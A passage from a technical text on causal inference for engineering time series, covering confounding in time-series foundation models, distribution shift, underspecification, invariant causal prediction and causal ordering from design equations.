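Bai tested how far real models depart from the true effect. In the main simulation, a confounder Z affects both the control X and the outcome Y:

Z(t) = 0.6 × Z(t−1) + noise

X(t) = 0.5 × X(t−1) + α × Z(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = 0.5 × Y(t−1) + X(t) + γ × Z(t−1) + noise

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit in the same step. Bai generated observational logs of 512 steps, in which α was above zero, and randomised logs, in which α was zero, so X varied independently of Z. For each log, the model made one forecast with the original future values of X and another with all of them raised by the same amount. The model's estimate of the effect was the change in the first forecast step divided by the change in X.

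The *confounding gap* is the average estimate from observational logs minus the average estimate from randomised logs. A model that finds the effect gives 1 in both cases, so its gap is zero. A model that never responds to X also has a gap of zero, so Bai also checked the size of the response. TimesFM-2.5, for example, had no gap without the add-on that lets it use other variables, because its forecast then didn't depend on X.

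Bai either hid Z completely, included only its past, or included both its past and its future. Changing X does not change the future of Z, so a model given both the past and the future of Z can find the effect of X, and ordinary least squares then has no gap. With only the past of Z, ordinary least squares estimates the coefficient of X correctly but must also predict the future of Z. Bai's version predicts it from the planned X, which is the same mistake as inferring the weather from the heater plan.

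The table shows how fast each model's gap grows as the confounding gets stronger, relative to the gap for least squares. A value of 1.5 means the gap grows one and a half times as fast.

| Model | Z hidden | Only the past of Z | Share of the gap left with the future of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | not tested | 89% |
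| TimesFM-2.5 with add-on | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% |

The last column is relative to the gap when the model is given only the past of Z. TabPFN-TS is instead compared with the hidden case, because it discards variables whose future values are unknown.

Three of the four models were more confounded than a simple regression. In nine settings where confounding was moderate to strong and the model was given only past values of Z, Chronos-2 estimated an average effect of 1.72 from observational logs and 0.75 from randomised ones. Bai found that the three models' gaps between observational and randomised estimates closely match those of a cruder regression that leaves out the previous value of Y. That regression's estimate of X's effect includes the lasting effects of earlier values of Z on Y.

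The models also predicted effects that didn't exist. When Bai removed X from the equation for Y and supplied only the past of Z, Chronos-2 predicted an effect of 0.47 from observational logs and zero from randomised ones. Longer logs didn't solve the problem. With 2,048 steps and Z hidden, Chronos-2's gap was still 0.98 in the nine settings.

TiRex-2 failed differently from the other models when given the future values of Z. Its estimate fell from 0.97 to 0.63 even with randomised logs, as if adding Z had reduced the control's influence on the forecast.

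### Cannot know, or does not use

When Z is hidden, a wrong answer may be unavoidable. To separate this from a failure to use available information, Bai built pairs of systems that produce the same joint distribution of X and Y but have different effects. In these systems the records are independent, and X = Z + noise. One pair, with all noise terms and Z having a variance of 1, is:

Y = X + Z + 2.5 × noise

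Y = 3 × Z + 1.5 × noise

In both systems, Y has a variance of 11.25 and a covariance of 3 with X, and regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1.5. But setting X one unit higher raises Y by 1 in the first system and doesn't change Y in the second. Without measurements of Z, no method can distinguish the two systems, so a model should give the same answer for both, and the models roughly did.

With Z supplied for both past and future, the effects become identifiable. Averaged over three kinds of pair, least squares recovered 100% of the difference between the two effects, Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 recovered 34%. Most of TiRex-2's error here therefore came from the model rather than from a limit of the data.

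The models contain some of the missing information. Bai fitted simple linear formulas to the numbers that Chronos-2 computes internally from a log. The formulas distinguished observational from randomised logs in 96% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 71% of the variation in the true effect across observational logs. The figures for TiRex-2 were 94% and 86%. This suggests that a repair could build on information the models already compute, though it doesn't prove that the forecasting part of either model could easily have used it.

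### Responses that are too small

Bai also used the wind and light tunnels that Gamella and colleagues built. The tunnels' controls move at random, so the true effects can be estimated from the full recordings, even though the controls are correlated by chance within short windows. In the wind tunnel, Bai asked how the load on the intake fan affects the air pressure, with the exhaust fan as the possible confounder. Chronos-2's predicted response was between 0.33 and 0.47 of the true effect, depending on how much exhaust-fan data it received, and TiRex-2's was about 0.2. These responses hardly changed with the chance correlation between the fans, which means the models mostly made little use of the intake-fan data, rather than correcting for the exhaust fan.

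Chronos-2's weak response can still be closer to the truth than the unstable response of least squares. When the models were not given the exhaust fan's future values, least squares had a typical error of 34.8 in single windows, compared with 11.3 for Chronos-2. The true effect was 16.4. When they were given those values, least squares did better, with an error of 7.9 compared with 10.5. In the light tunnel, where several other settings were also changing, least squares did worse than Chronos-2 in every case.

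In *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, Won (2026) studied weak responses in simulated mechanical systems driven by an outside force. The force in the recorded history is random and has no common cause with the motion, so confounding cannot explain any error. For each history, Won changed the future force in six ways, for example by doubling it, removing it or adding a sudden step. Simulating the future with and without each change, from the same starting state, gives the exact effect of that change. An error of 0 means a model predicted this effect perfectly, and an error of 1 is as bad as predicting no effect.

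TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS had errors of about 1 on every system. In their standard form, they relate each output only to the input at the same moment, but a mass on a spring keeps swinging after a push. When Won gave TimesFM-2.5 the previous 32 inputs as additional variables, its errors fell to between 0.40 and 0.87.

Chronos-2 uses earlier inputs, and its predicted effects usually had the right direction, but they were only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size, depending on the system. On a simple oscillator, Chronos-2's error fell from 0.94 with 128 samples of history to 0.57 with 8,192. An ARX model, which predicts each output from a weighted sum of a few earlier outputs and inputs, had an error of 0.02 with 256 samples, 1/32 as many. The comparison favours ARX because an oscillator follows an equation of that form.

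Multiplying Chronos-2's answers by a constant would hardly help, because their shape over time is also wrong. With 4,096 samples, the best constant would reduce the oscillator error only to 0.56. Adding random noise to the recorded output before forecasting helped much more, reducing the error from 0.67 to 0.36 with 1,024 samples, although noise makes ARX worse. Won suspects that clean histories of driven systems differ from the data Chronos-2 was trained on, but the experiments don't identify the mechanism.

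Newer models may behave differently. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) announced a successor to TimesFM-2.5 that forecasts several variables together. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested this successor, other recent forecasters and large language models on simulated histories in which somebody had repeatedly set the inputs. Every model had at least 48% less error than a naive forecast when a future event repeated an earlier setting, but all did much worse when the event went beyond the settings in the history. They left confounded inputs to future work, so their results don't show whether the newer models still have the problem that Bai found.

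### Training on simulated interventions

If forecasters return associations because of their training data, different training data should change their answers. Bai trained Chronos-2 further on 3,000 simulated series in which X was randomised, using the ordinary forecasting objective. The training took five to eight minutes on a laptop. In the nine settings, the confounding gap shrank by 78% when the model was given only the past of Z, and by 82% when it was also given Z's future. The gap also shrank in a simulation with curved relationships, although the training series contained no such relationships.

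The retrained model's estimates also depend on the effects in the extra training series. In an early version, X always had a positive effect in those series, and the model estimated an effect of 0.24 when there was none, even from randomised logs. Adding series with zero and negative effects largely removed this error. For a system like Bai's matched pairs with Z hidden, no training can make the model recover the missing effect from the log. Training can only replace the association with a guess based on the simulated systems.

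Retraining also made Chronos-2 less accurate at ordinary forecasting. On 200 hourly series, its average error rose by 47%, although the median rose by only 10%. Bai reduced this loss of accuracy by mixing in artificial series like those from the model's original training, and by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Over three runs, this version reduced the gap by 52% with the past of Z and 61% with its future, while the average forecasting error rose by 1.4%.

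However, the lighter retraining mainly brought Chronos-2 to the level of an ordinary regression. With the past of Z as input, its estimate from observational logs fell from 1.72 to 1.46, close to the least-squares estimate of 1.42. The true value was 1. On the matched pairs with Z supplied, it recovered 61% of the difference in effects, compared with 75% for the original model. Full retraining recovered only 48%. The fully retrained model also overestimated responses in the light tunnel by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so an engineer could not assume that a retrained model gives the right size of effect on a new machine.

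### Where classical identification still wins

After Won trained Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on 3,000 simulated series from driven systems, its predicted effects rose to between 0.83 and 0.96 of their true size. The table gives the errors with 1,024 samples of history. "Best classical" is whichever of six standard identification methods did best on the test, which an engineer could not know in advance. The last column gives the errors for models with the correct equations, whose parameters Won estimated from the same history.

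| Simulated system | Chronos-2 | Retrained Chronos-2 | Best classical | Known equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response with a delay | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Oscillator | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 | not tested |
| Two combined oscillators | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.10 | not tested |
| Oscillator with a stiffening spring | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Oscillator with a saturating output | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
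| Oscillator with friction | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Classical methods did best on systems that a simple equation fits. The retrained Chronos-2 did better than they did on systems with saturation and friction, even though its training series had not included friction. But a grey-box model, which requires an engineer to know the form of the equations, was practically exact on all three nonlinear systems where Won tried it. A specialised network trained on the same 3,000 series did nearly as well as the retrained Chronos-2, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the new data rather than from Chronos-2's earlier training.

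Training can make up for a history with too little excitation. When the recorded input was a single sine wave, the retrained model had an error of 0.23 on the system with a delay, compared with 0.78 for ARX. The simulated systems provided the missing information, so this works only if the real system resembles them.

Measured systems were harder. Nobody can rerun a recording with a different input, so Won compared forecasts made with the actual future input. These scores show how well a model uses the input, but they can't confirm that it predicts the input's effect correctly. On Silverbox, an electronic circuit, retraining raised the error from 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.08 for ARX. The circuit oscillates about once every nine samples, faster than the systems in the training data. Resampling the recording to slow it down reduced the retrained model's error to 0.27, so the mismatch in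 speed explains part of the failure.

On a beam that sticks and slips as a machine shakes it, the retrained model's error was 0.20, against 0.05 for the best classical method. Classical identification also did better on a measured system with a saturating part, by 0.13 to 0.18. On a pair of water tanks, neither method was clearly better. The retraining also raised the median error on hourly forecasts from 0.69 to 0.89, and Won advises using the retrained model only for what-if queries.

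### Separating the forecast from the response

In Won's simulations, models that forecast better usually answered what-if questions better too, because the input caused much of the motion. In a building, the weather and stored heat can dominate the forecast, so a model can forecast well even if it gets the effect of heating wrong. Wang measured both kinds of error by simulating the same days twice with different thermostat settings. For a heated building in Chicago, a grey-box model fitted to ordinary records had the lowest forecasting error of the models tested, 0.76 degrees, but its error on the effect of the thermostat change was 1.36 degrees. For a cooled building in Phoenix, a model fitted the same way got the direction of the effect wrong 99% of the time, though its forecasts were also poor.

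Wang therefore left a foundation model unchanged and used it only to forecast what the temperature would be without heating or cooling. A small physical equation then adds the effect of the heating or cooling. The equation's form guarantees that heating warms the building and cooling cools it, whatever parameters are fitted to the data. This reduced the error in the estimated effect to 0.75 degrees in Chicago and 0.25 in Phoenix, compared with 0.91 and 0.33 for a foundation model that received the control and the weather as extra variables.

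The equation needs one to three days in which somebody deliberately varies the control. For the tests of effects, Wang fitted it to the difference between two simulated runs with identical weather and occupants. The operator of a real building can't repeat a day, and so would have to separate the effect of the heating from those of the weather and the occupants.

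## Why do models fitted to past data fail when conditions change?

A forecasting model can be wrong on what-if queries while its ordinary forecasts stay accurate. The ordinary forecasts can also fail if conditions differ from those in the data the model was fitted to, a difference called a *distribution shift*. Such a shift can cause three kinds of failure, and a single motor can illustrate all three.

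Suppose the motor runs at either 8 or 12 amps. Its winding settles at 0.5 × current² degrees above the surrounding air, or 32 and 72 degrees respectively. A nearby conveyor happens to run only when the motor runs at 12 amps.

A model can fail when its inputs move outside the recorded range. An engineer fits the straight line 10 × current − 48 to the log, and it exactly matches the recorded 32 degrees at 8 amps and 72 degrees at 12 amps. When a new product requires 20 amps, the line predicts 152 degrees, but the winding reaches 200. The engineer correctly identified current as the cause but wrongly assumed that its effect was linear.

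A model that relies on a non-causal correlation can fail when that correlation breaks. Another engineer predicts that the winding will be at 72 degrees when the conveyor is on and 32 when it is off, which also fits the log perfectly. Then the factory moves the conveyor's work to the night shift, when the motor runs at 8 amps. The engineer's model predicts 72 degrees, but the winding stays at 32. The prediction fails even though the motor works as before and its current is still within the recorded range.

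The mechanism itself can change. When dust blocks the motor's vents, for example, the winding settles at 0.75 × current² degrees. At 12 amps it reaches 108 degrees, but even the formula that was correct before the blockage gives 72.

These failures need different remedies. An engineer who knows that heating grows with the square of the current can avoid the error at 20 amps, and one who knows that the conveyor doesn't heat the motor can avoid the error on the night shift. Neither fact corrects the error caused by the dust. Correcting that error requires new measurements or a model that includes the vents.

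### When a new policy changes the relation

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a change of policy can alter the relations that economists fitted under the old policy, because people act on their expectations, which depend on the policy. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose a utility sets a new electricity price every day. Let p be today's price in cents, relative to its long-run average. Households put off their laundry if they expect tomorrow to be cheaper, so their daily use in kilowatt-hours is

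use = 20 − 2 × (p − expected price tomorrow)

Under the utility's current policy, when today's price is p cents, tomorrow's price averages 0.8 × p. Households have learned this, so they use 20 − 0.4 × p kilowatt-hours, and in a regression of use on price, each extra cent lowers use by 0.4 kilowatt-hours. There is no confounder, and the estimate is correct as long as the policy lasts.

Now the utility starts choosing each day's price independently of the previous day's. Households expect tomorrow's price to be average, so each extra cent lowers today's use by 2 kilowatt-hours, five times as much as before. If the utility instead raises the price permanently, households expect the same price tomorrow and have no reason to wait, so their use doesn't fall. The 2 in the equation stays the same under all three policies, but the fitted 0.4 depends on both that 2 and the old pricing rule.

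The same thing can happen in machines, which have no expectations. In the room with the thermostat, 70% of a temperature error carried over to the next hour when the controller's gain was 0.4, but only 50% did when the gain was 0.8. A forecasting model fitted at a gain of 0.4 would be wrong at 0.8, although the room itself hadn't changed.

### Models that differ only where there are no data

The square law, the straight line and the conveyor rule all fit the motor's log perfectly, but for 20 amps with the conveyor running, they predict 200, 152 and 72 degrees respectively. This is *underspecification*, in which many models fit the data equally well and differ only where there are no data. A single reading at 20 amps would help to choose between these three, but another year of the same log would not.

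A large neural network can fit the same records in far more than three ways. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what such a network had learned about planetary motion. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on the positions of planets and suns in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of orbits in new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

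The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further to output the strength of the force, then used a formula-finding program to summarise its answers. The program returned a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't contain the distance. When the program summarised the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

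Part of this task may have been impossible, because a planet's path hardly depends on its mass, even though the force on it does. But this can't explain why the distance was missing from the formulas, since the recorded positions determine the distance.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the true one. The original training had required only legal next moves, so the network didn't need to distinguish between the two boards.

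### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Kepler to Newton* what would have to change for a transformer to learn about forces. They used a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun, and built three assumptions into the network or its training.

The first was that space is smooth. The earlier network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, like words. Even after training, its internal representation captured the bins' positions only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues therefore represented the coordinates as numbers.

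This made long forecasts unstable, because small errors accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second assumption was that a forecast should tolerate such errors, so the researchers added random noise to past positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, the network made better forecasts than the best version that used bins.

The network still didn't calculate forces precisely. When it received the last 100 positions as input, its internal numbers contained an almost exact description of the orbit's ellipse, like Kepler's. The third assumption was that the next position depends only on the immediate past. When the researchers limited the input to the last two positions, the internal numbers contained the force. A simple linear formula based on those numbers could explain 99.9% of the variation in force, compared with about 90% for the network with 100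 positions.

The network with 100 positions forecast better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing a model by its forecasting error would therefore have favoured the ellipse. But if something pushed the planet onto a different orbit, its earlier positions would fit only the old ellipse, while the law of force would still hold. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this. They also had to know which quantities to look for, and the limit of two positions comes from physics. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration, which can be estimated from three successive positions, so two are enough to predict the next.

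### Forecasting cyclones stronger than any in the data

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) directly tests how a weather model performs outside the range of its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. The full training data covered 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. This removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they trained another version on data that lacked a random quarter but kept all these cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

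They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained on all the data and those trained without a random quarter of it forecast the storms' growth fairly well but underestimated their strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

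This did not show up in the usual scores. All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The networks could partly generalize from one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the networks still forecast that Category 5 storms in that ocean would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the network trained without that ocean's strong cyclones did about as well as the one trained on all the data. But storms outside the tropics didn't help, although many with equally low pressure remained in the training data. Those storms get their energy differently, and their winds are related to pressure in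 a different way. The forecasts therefore depended on whether the training data contained strong storms with the same mechanism, not just equally low pressures.

This experiment covered only one network and one kind of storm. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a newer model, FGN, predicted storm locations better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. FGN's training data included strong cyclones, so these results don't show whether it could forecast them without such examples.

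Extrapolation may be easier for other tasks. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall model that was trained without the most severe storms but still generated many storms in the withheld range. However, the user specifies how long and how intense the storm should be, whereas a forecaster has to work out from the weather that a severe storm is coming.

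### Predictors that survive an intervention

Gamella and colleagues used the light tunnel to test what happens when a non-causal correlation breaks. They fitted linear regressions with different predictors to 100 records to predict the infrared reading of the first light sensor. They then tested each regression on records from experiments in which they had changed the light source, a polariser or the settings of various sensors.

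The regression that predicted the infrared reading from the light source's red, green and blue settings, which directly affect it, was the most stable across all the experiments. Regressions that also included other sensor readings had smaller errors under the original conditions, but they did worse whenever an experiment affected those extra predictors. For example, the same sensor's visible-light reading is a good predictor because it responds to the same light, but changing the exposure time for visible light alters that reading without affecting the infrared one.

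An engineer who chooses predictors by their accuracy on held-out records from the same log would therefore choose the less stable model. This is reasonable if nobody changes the equipment, but even small changes can make a model fail. In the wind tunnel, Gamella and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the hatch's position from a short series of pressure readings. The network could fail when they changed only the number of measurements the barometer averages for each reading.

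### Using several regimes to find causes

If causal relations stay the same when other relations change, an analyst can look for relations that stay the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction. It uses records from several regimes, such as different seasons or operating modes, to find the direct causes of one target variable:

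1. Take every possible set of candidate predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the regression of the target on these predictors has the same coefficients and the same error variance in every regime.
3. Report only the variables that appear in *every* set that passes.

For example, let X be a motor's load, Y the temperature of its winding and Z the temperature of its casing, each expressed as a distance from its average in suitable units:

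Y = X + noise

Z = Y + noise

Both noise terms are independent with a variance of 1. The load has a variance of 1 in the quiet season and 4 in the busy season. The target is Y, and with unlimited data the regressions are:

| Predictors | Quiet season | Error variance | Busy season | Error variance | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | No |
| X | X | 1 | X | 1 | Yes |
| Z | 0.67 × Z | 0.67 | 0.83 × Z | 0.83 | No |
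| X and Z | 0.5 × X + 0.5 × Z | 0.5 | 0.5 × X + 0.5 × Z | 0.5 | Yes |

The load is the only variable in both of the sets that pass, so the method reports it as a cause of the winding temperature, even though the casing temperature is the better predictor in both seasons. The set with the load and the casing temperature passes because the casing still responds to the winding in the same way. If the casing sensor were less accurate in a third regime, this set would fail as well.

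If all the tests have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a stable set, the probability that every reported variable is a direct cause is at least 95%. The method doesn't need faithfulness, and the analyst doesn't need to know what changed between the regimes. But Peters and colleagues require several other things:

- The target's own equation and noise must be the same in every regime. Dust in the vents would violate this condition.
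- The regimes must differ in ways that matter. With a single regime, the empty set passes, so the method reports nothing.
- No hidden variable may affect both the target and its causes. Under further assumptions, including faithfulness, the method can tolerate such variables, but a reported variable may then affect the target only indirectly.
- The target must not affect its own causes. This rules out a thermostat that responds to the temperature within a single reading.

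The method is conservative. If the target's equation changes between regimes, the tests will usually reject every set, and the analyst gets no answer instead of a wrong one. This caution also means the method can miss real causes. Checking every set becomes slow as candidates are added, since 20 candidates form more than a million sets.

A plant's log doesn't always show when one regime ended and another began. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) test whether a regression stays the same across many stretches of time, so the analyst doesn't have to identify the regimes first. Their method can also find effects within a single time step, which Granger's test misses. It still requires the predictors' behaviour to change over time, so a plant that runs the same way all year provides no information.

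If the analyst divides the log, the division must not depend on anything the target affects, as *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) points out. The analyst can safely divide the motor's log by month, but not by whether the overheating alarm rang, because the target affects the alarm.

Invariant causal prediction can thus find causes in records that nobody collected for that purpose, provided that something changed during the recording. But the analyst has to assume that the change did not alter the target's equation. A stable regression doesn't prove this, because a non-causal relation can also stay stable if none of the regimes disturbs it. In the motor's log from the start of this section, for example, the conveyor rule held until the factory changed the schedule.

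### Must an adaptable agent have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that performs well under all conditions must have learned a causal model, even if it was trained only to perform well. In their setting, an agent sees some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Conditions change through interventions on the world's variables, including random choices between several interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

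According to the theorem, for almost all such tasks, the agent's best decisions under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak effects. For small losses in payoff, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the loss. The theorem requires that the best decision depend on the state of the world, since otherwise the agent could always do the same thing.

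The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent can keep a repair crew on standby for 30 euros, and a motor that overheats without a crew causes 100 euros of damage. An observer tells the agent that somebody will force the motor's load high with probability q, and will otherwise keep the motor cool. If the agent starts calling the crew once q exceeds 0.6, the expected damage at q = 0.6 must be 30 euros, so the overall probability of overheating is 0.3. A forced high load must therefore cause overheating with probability 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Repeating the question with a forced low load shows whether the load makes a difference. With enough questions of this kind, the observer can reconstruct the whole model.

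The theorem assumes an agent that already makes good decisions under every intervention. It doesn't cover how the agent could have learned to do so, so it doesn't show that a causal model can be recovered from passive data. A log in which high load and overheating occur together may not show whether the load causes the overheating, and the best decision under a forced high load can depend on whether it does. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. The limits on causal discovery therefore apply to adaptation too, because training only on a log that doesn't determine the causal model can't guarantee good decisions under every intervention.

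The condition requires the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't see. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the model. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the world's variables, such as forecasts or diagnoses. This excludes a controller that changes the temperature it measures, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases.

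## What does an engineering design model add?

Training on a log can't give an agent more causal structure than the log determines, but the people who built the system have other knowledge of it. Take a small water line, in which a pump pushes water through a valve and then past an electric heater. The log contains the pressure drop across the valve, the flow, the heater's power and the rise in the water's temperature. The design model of this line combines several kinds of knowledge:

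| Source | What it shows about the water line | What it adds to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Piping and instrumentation diagram | Water passes through the valve, then the heater | Which variables could affect each other |
| Conservation laws | The water gains as much heat as the heater supplies | The form of an equation |
| Component data | The flow meter is accurate to within 1% | The range of a parameter |
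| Control logic | No program changes the heater's power, so only the operator does | Which variables respond to which |
| Sensor locations | No sensor measures the pressure in the water main | Which causes are missing from the log |

For example, if a second line draws from the same main, an engineer who has seen the diagram and the sensor locations knows that pressure surges could be a hidden common cause of both flows.

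The documents also help analysts interpret the log. Siang and colleagues warn that a column labelled as a measurement may contain a calculated value, and advise checking the control logic. If the software calculates the temperature rise from the power and the flow, a discovery algorithm will find a perfect relationship that only reflects the software's arithmetic. Maintenance records help show which sensors are reliable, and conservation laws can reveal a faulty one. For example, if the water appears to gain more heat than the heater supplies, a sensor is probably wrong.

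A pipe on a diagram makes an effect possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a valve may be closed. Heat and vibration can also travel where there is no pipe. Effects can run against the flow. Partly closing a valve downstream of the heater can slow the water upstream of it, so ruling out all such effects would exclude real ones.

### Equations without a direction

Physical laws are usually equations, and an equation alone doesn't determine which variable is the cause. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Its current I and voltage V follow

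I = C dV/dt

where C is the capacitance and dV/dt is how fast the voltage changes. If C is 0.01 farads, a voltage that rises by 2 volts per second goes with a current of 0.02 amps.

With a voltage supply, the user turns a dial to set the voltage and the capacitor draws the current given by the equation, so the voltage causes the current. With a current supply, the user sets the current and the voltage rises or falls at the rate given by the equation, so the current causes the voltage.

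The two setups can produce identical logs. But suppose someone installs a capacitor with twice the capacitance and repeats the same settings. With the voltage supply, the voltage behaves as before and the current doubles. With the current supply, the current behaves as before and the voltage changes half as fast. The equation is correct in both cases, but to predict the result, an engineer also needs to know which supply is connected, which the circuit's schematic shows.

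### Simon's causal ordering

In 1953 Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, showed how a few externally set variables can determine the directions in a whole set of equations. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, describe his method, which works as follows:

1. List the variables that something outside the system sets, and treat them as known.
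2. Find a group of equations that contains exactly as many unknown variables as equations, and that has no smaller group like this inside it.
3. Solve the group for its unknowns. Draw arrows to them from the known variables in the same equations.
4. Treat the solved variables as known, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no equations are left.

For the water line, let p be the pressure drop across the valve in kilopascals, R the valve's resistance, q the flow in litres per second, W the heater's power in kilowatts and T the temperature rise in degrees. If the pressure drop is proportional to the flow, the equations are

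p = R × q

W = 4.2 × q × T

The 4.2 is the number of kilojoules it takes to warm a litre of water by one degree.

Suppose the pump keeps the pressure drop at 200 kilopascals, and the operator sets the valve's resistance to 100 and the heater to 42 kilowatts. The first equation then has one unknown, the flow, which is 2 litres per second. Arrows run from the pressure drop and the valve to the flow. That leaves one unknown in the second equation, the temperature rise, which is 5 degrees. Arrows run from the flow and the heater to the temperature rise.

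A metering pump instead delivers a fixed flow, whatever the pressure. If it delivers 2 litres per second, the unknown in the first equation is the pressure drop, which is again 200 kilopascals. Arrows run from the flow and the valve to the pressure drop. The second equation gives 5 degrees as before. Both pumps give the same five numbers, but with the metering pump no chain of arrows leads from the valve to the temperature.

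If the operator doubles the valve's resistance, the first pump delivers only 1 litre per second, and the temperature rise doubles to 10 degrees. With the metering pump, the pressure drop doubles and the temperature rise stays at 5 degrees. So whether the valve affects the temperature depends on the pump, which neither equation describes.

If a controller adjusted the first pump's speed to hold the flow constant, that pump would behave like the metering pump. Switching a controller on can therefore change the equipment's causal graph, so an analyst needs to know which parts of the log were recorded with the controller on and which with it off.

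Simon's method needs causal knowledge in addition to equations. Weinberger points out in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* that it is already a causal fact that something outside the system sets a variable. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) adds that the equations must be structural, meaning that each describes a separate mechanism. Replacing the water line's second equation with the sum of both equations would leave the solutions unchanged, but with the first pump, the method would then draw false direct arrows from the valve and the pressure drop to the temperature. Koopmans's prankster altered the demand equation in the same way.

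The method requires only a list of which variables appear in which equation, so an engineer can use it before measuring any coefficients. Searching for the smallest groups can be slow in a large system. Blom and colleagues prove that a faster method, which first pairs each equation with one of its variables, always gives the same result.

### Equilibrium and feedback

Simon's method can give a surprising order for a system that has settled down. In a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, deeper water presses harder on the drain, so more flows out. The level settles when the outflow equals the inflow. In suitable units, the settled bathtub follows these equations:

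outflow = inflow

outflow = drain size × pressure

pressure = gravity × depth

The inflow, the drain size and gravity are set from outside. The first equation gives the outflow, the second then gives the pressure, and the third gives the depth. The arrows therefore run from outflow to pressure to depth, whereas from moment to moment the depth determines the pressure, which determines the outflow.

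This order leads to some correct predictions. A bigger drain lowers the settled pressure and depth but doesn't change the settled outflow. Blom and colleagues imagine moving the bathtub to the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong. The water would settle six times as deep, at the same pressure and outflow. But the arrow from outflow to pressure doesn't mean that someone can get a new settled pressure by setting the outflow. If someone pumped water out at a fixed rate different from the inflow, the level would never settle.

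A discovery algorithm can return the same graph. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) reports that the researcher Dash simulated bathtubs until they settled and got this graph by running the PC algorithm on the results. Dash called it the causal graph, but it has no straightforward causal interpretation.

The order becomes intuitive again if the engineer models how the depth changes, as Weinberger explains. The first equation is then

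rate of change of depth = inflow − outflow

The past determines the present depth, so the engineer can treat it as known. This depth determines the pressure, and the pressure and drain size determine the outflow, which then affects the later depth. The engineer can use this order for a log with a reading every few seconds, and the settled order to compare bathtubs that have had time to settle.

Feedback causes a different difficulty. Suppose the water line with the first pump gets a thermostatic valve, which opens as the water gets warmer, so that R = 200 − 20 × T. The flow, the temperature rise and the valve's resistance are now three unknowns in three equations that can only be solved together. Simon's method draws arrows from the pressure drop and the heater to the group as a whole, but gives no order within it. To find that order, the engineer has to know how the parts work: the valve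 responds to the temperature, the flow responds to the valve, and the temperature responds to the flow.

### Adding design knowledge to a discovery algorithm

Many discovery algorithms accept a list of arrows that the graph must or must not contain. *Causal Discovery based on Observational Data and Process Knowledge in Industrial Processes* (Cao, Su and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this helps, using a year of hourly data from a Canadian refinery's catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

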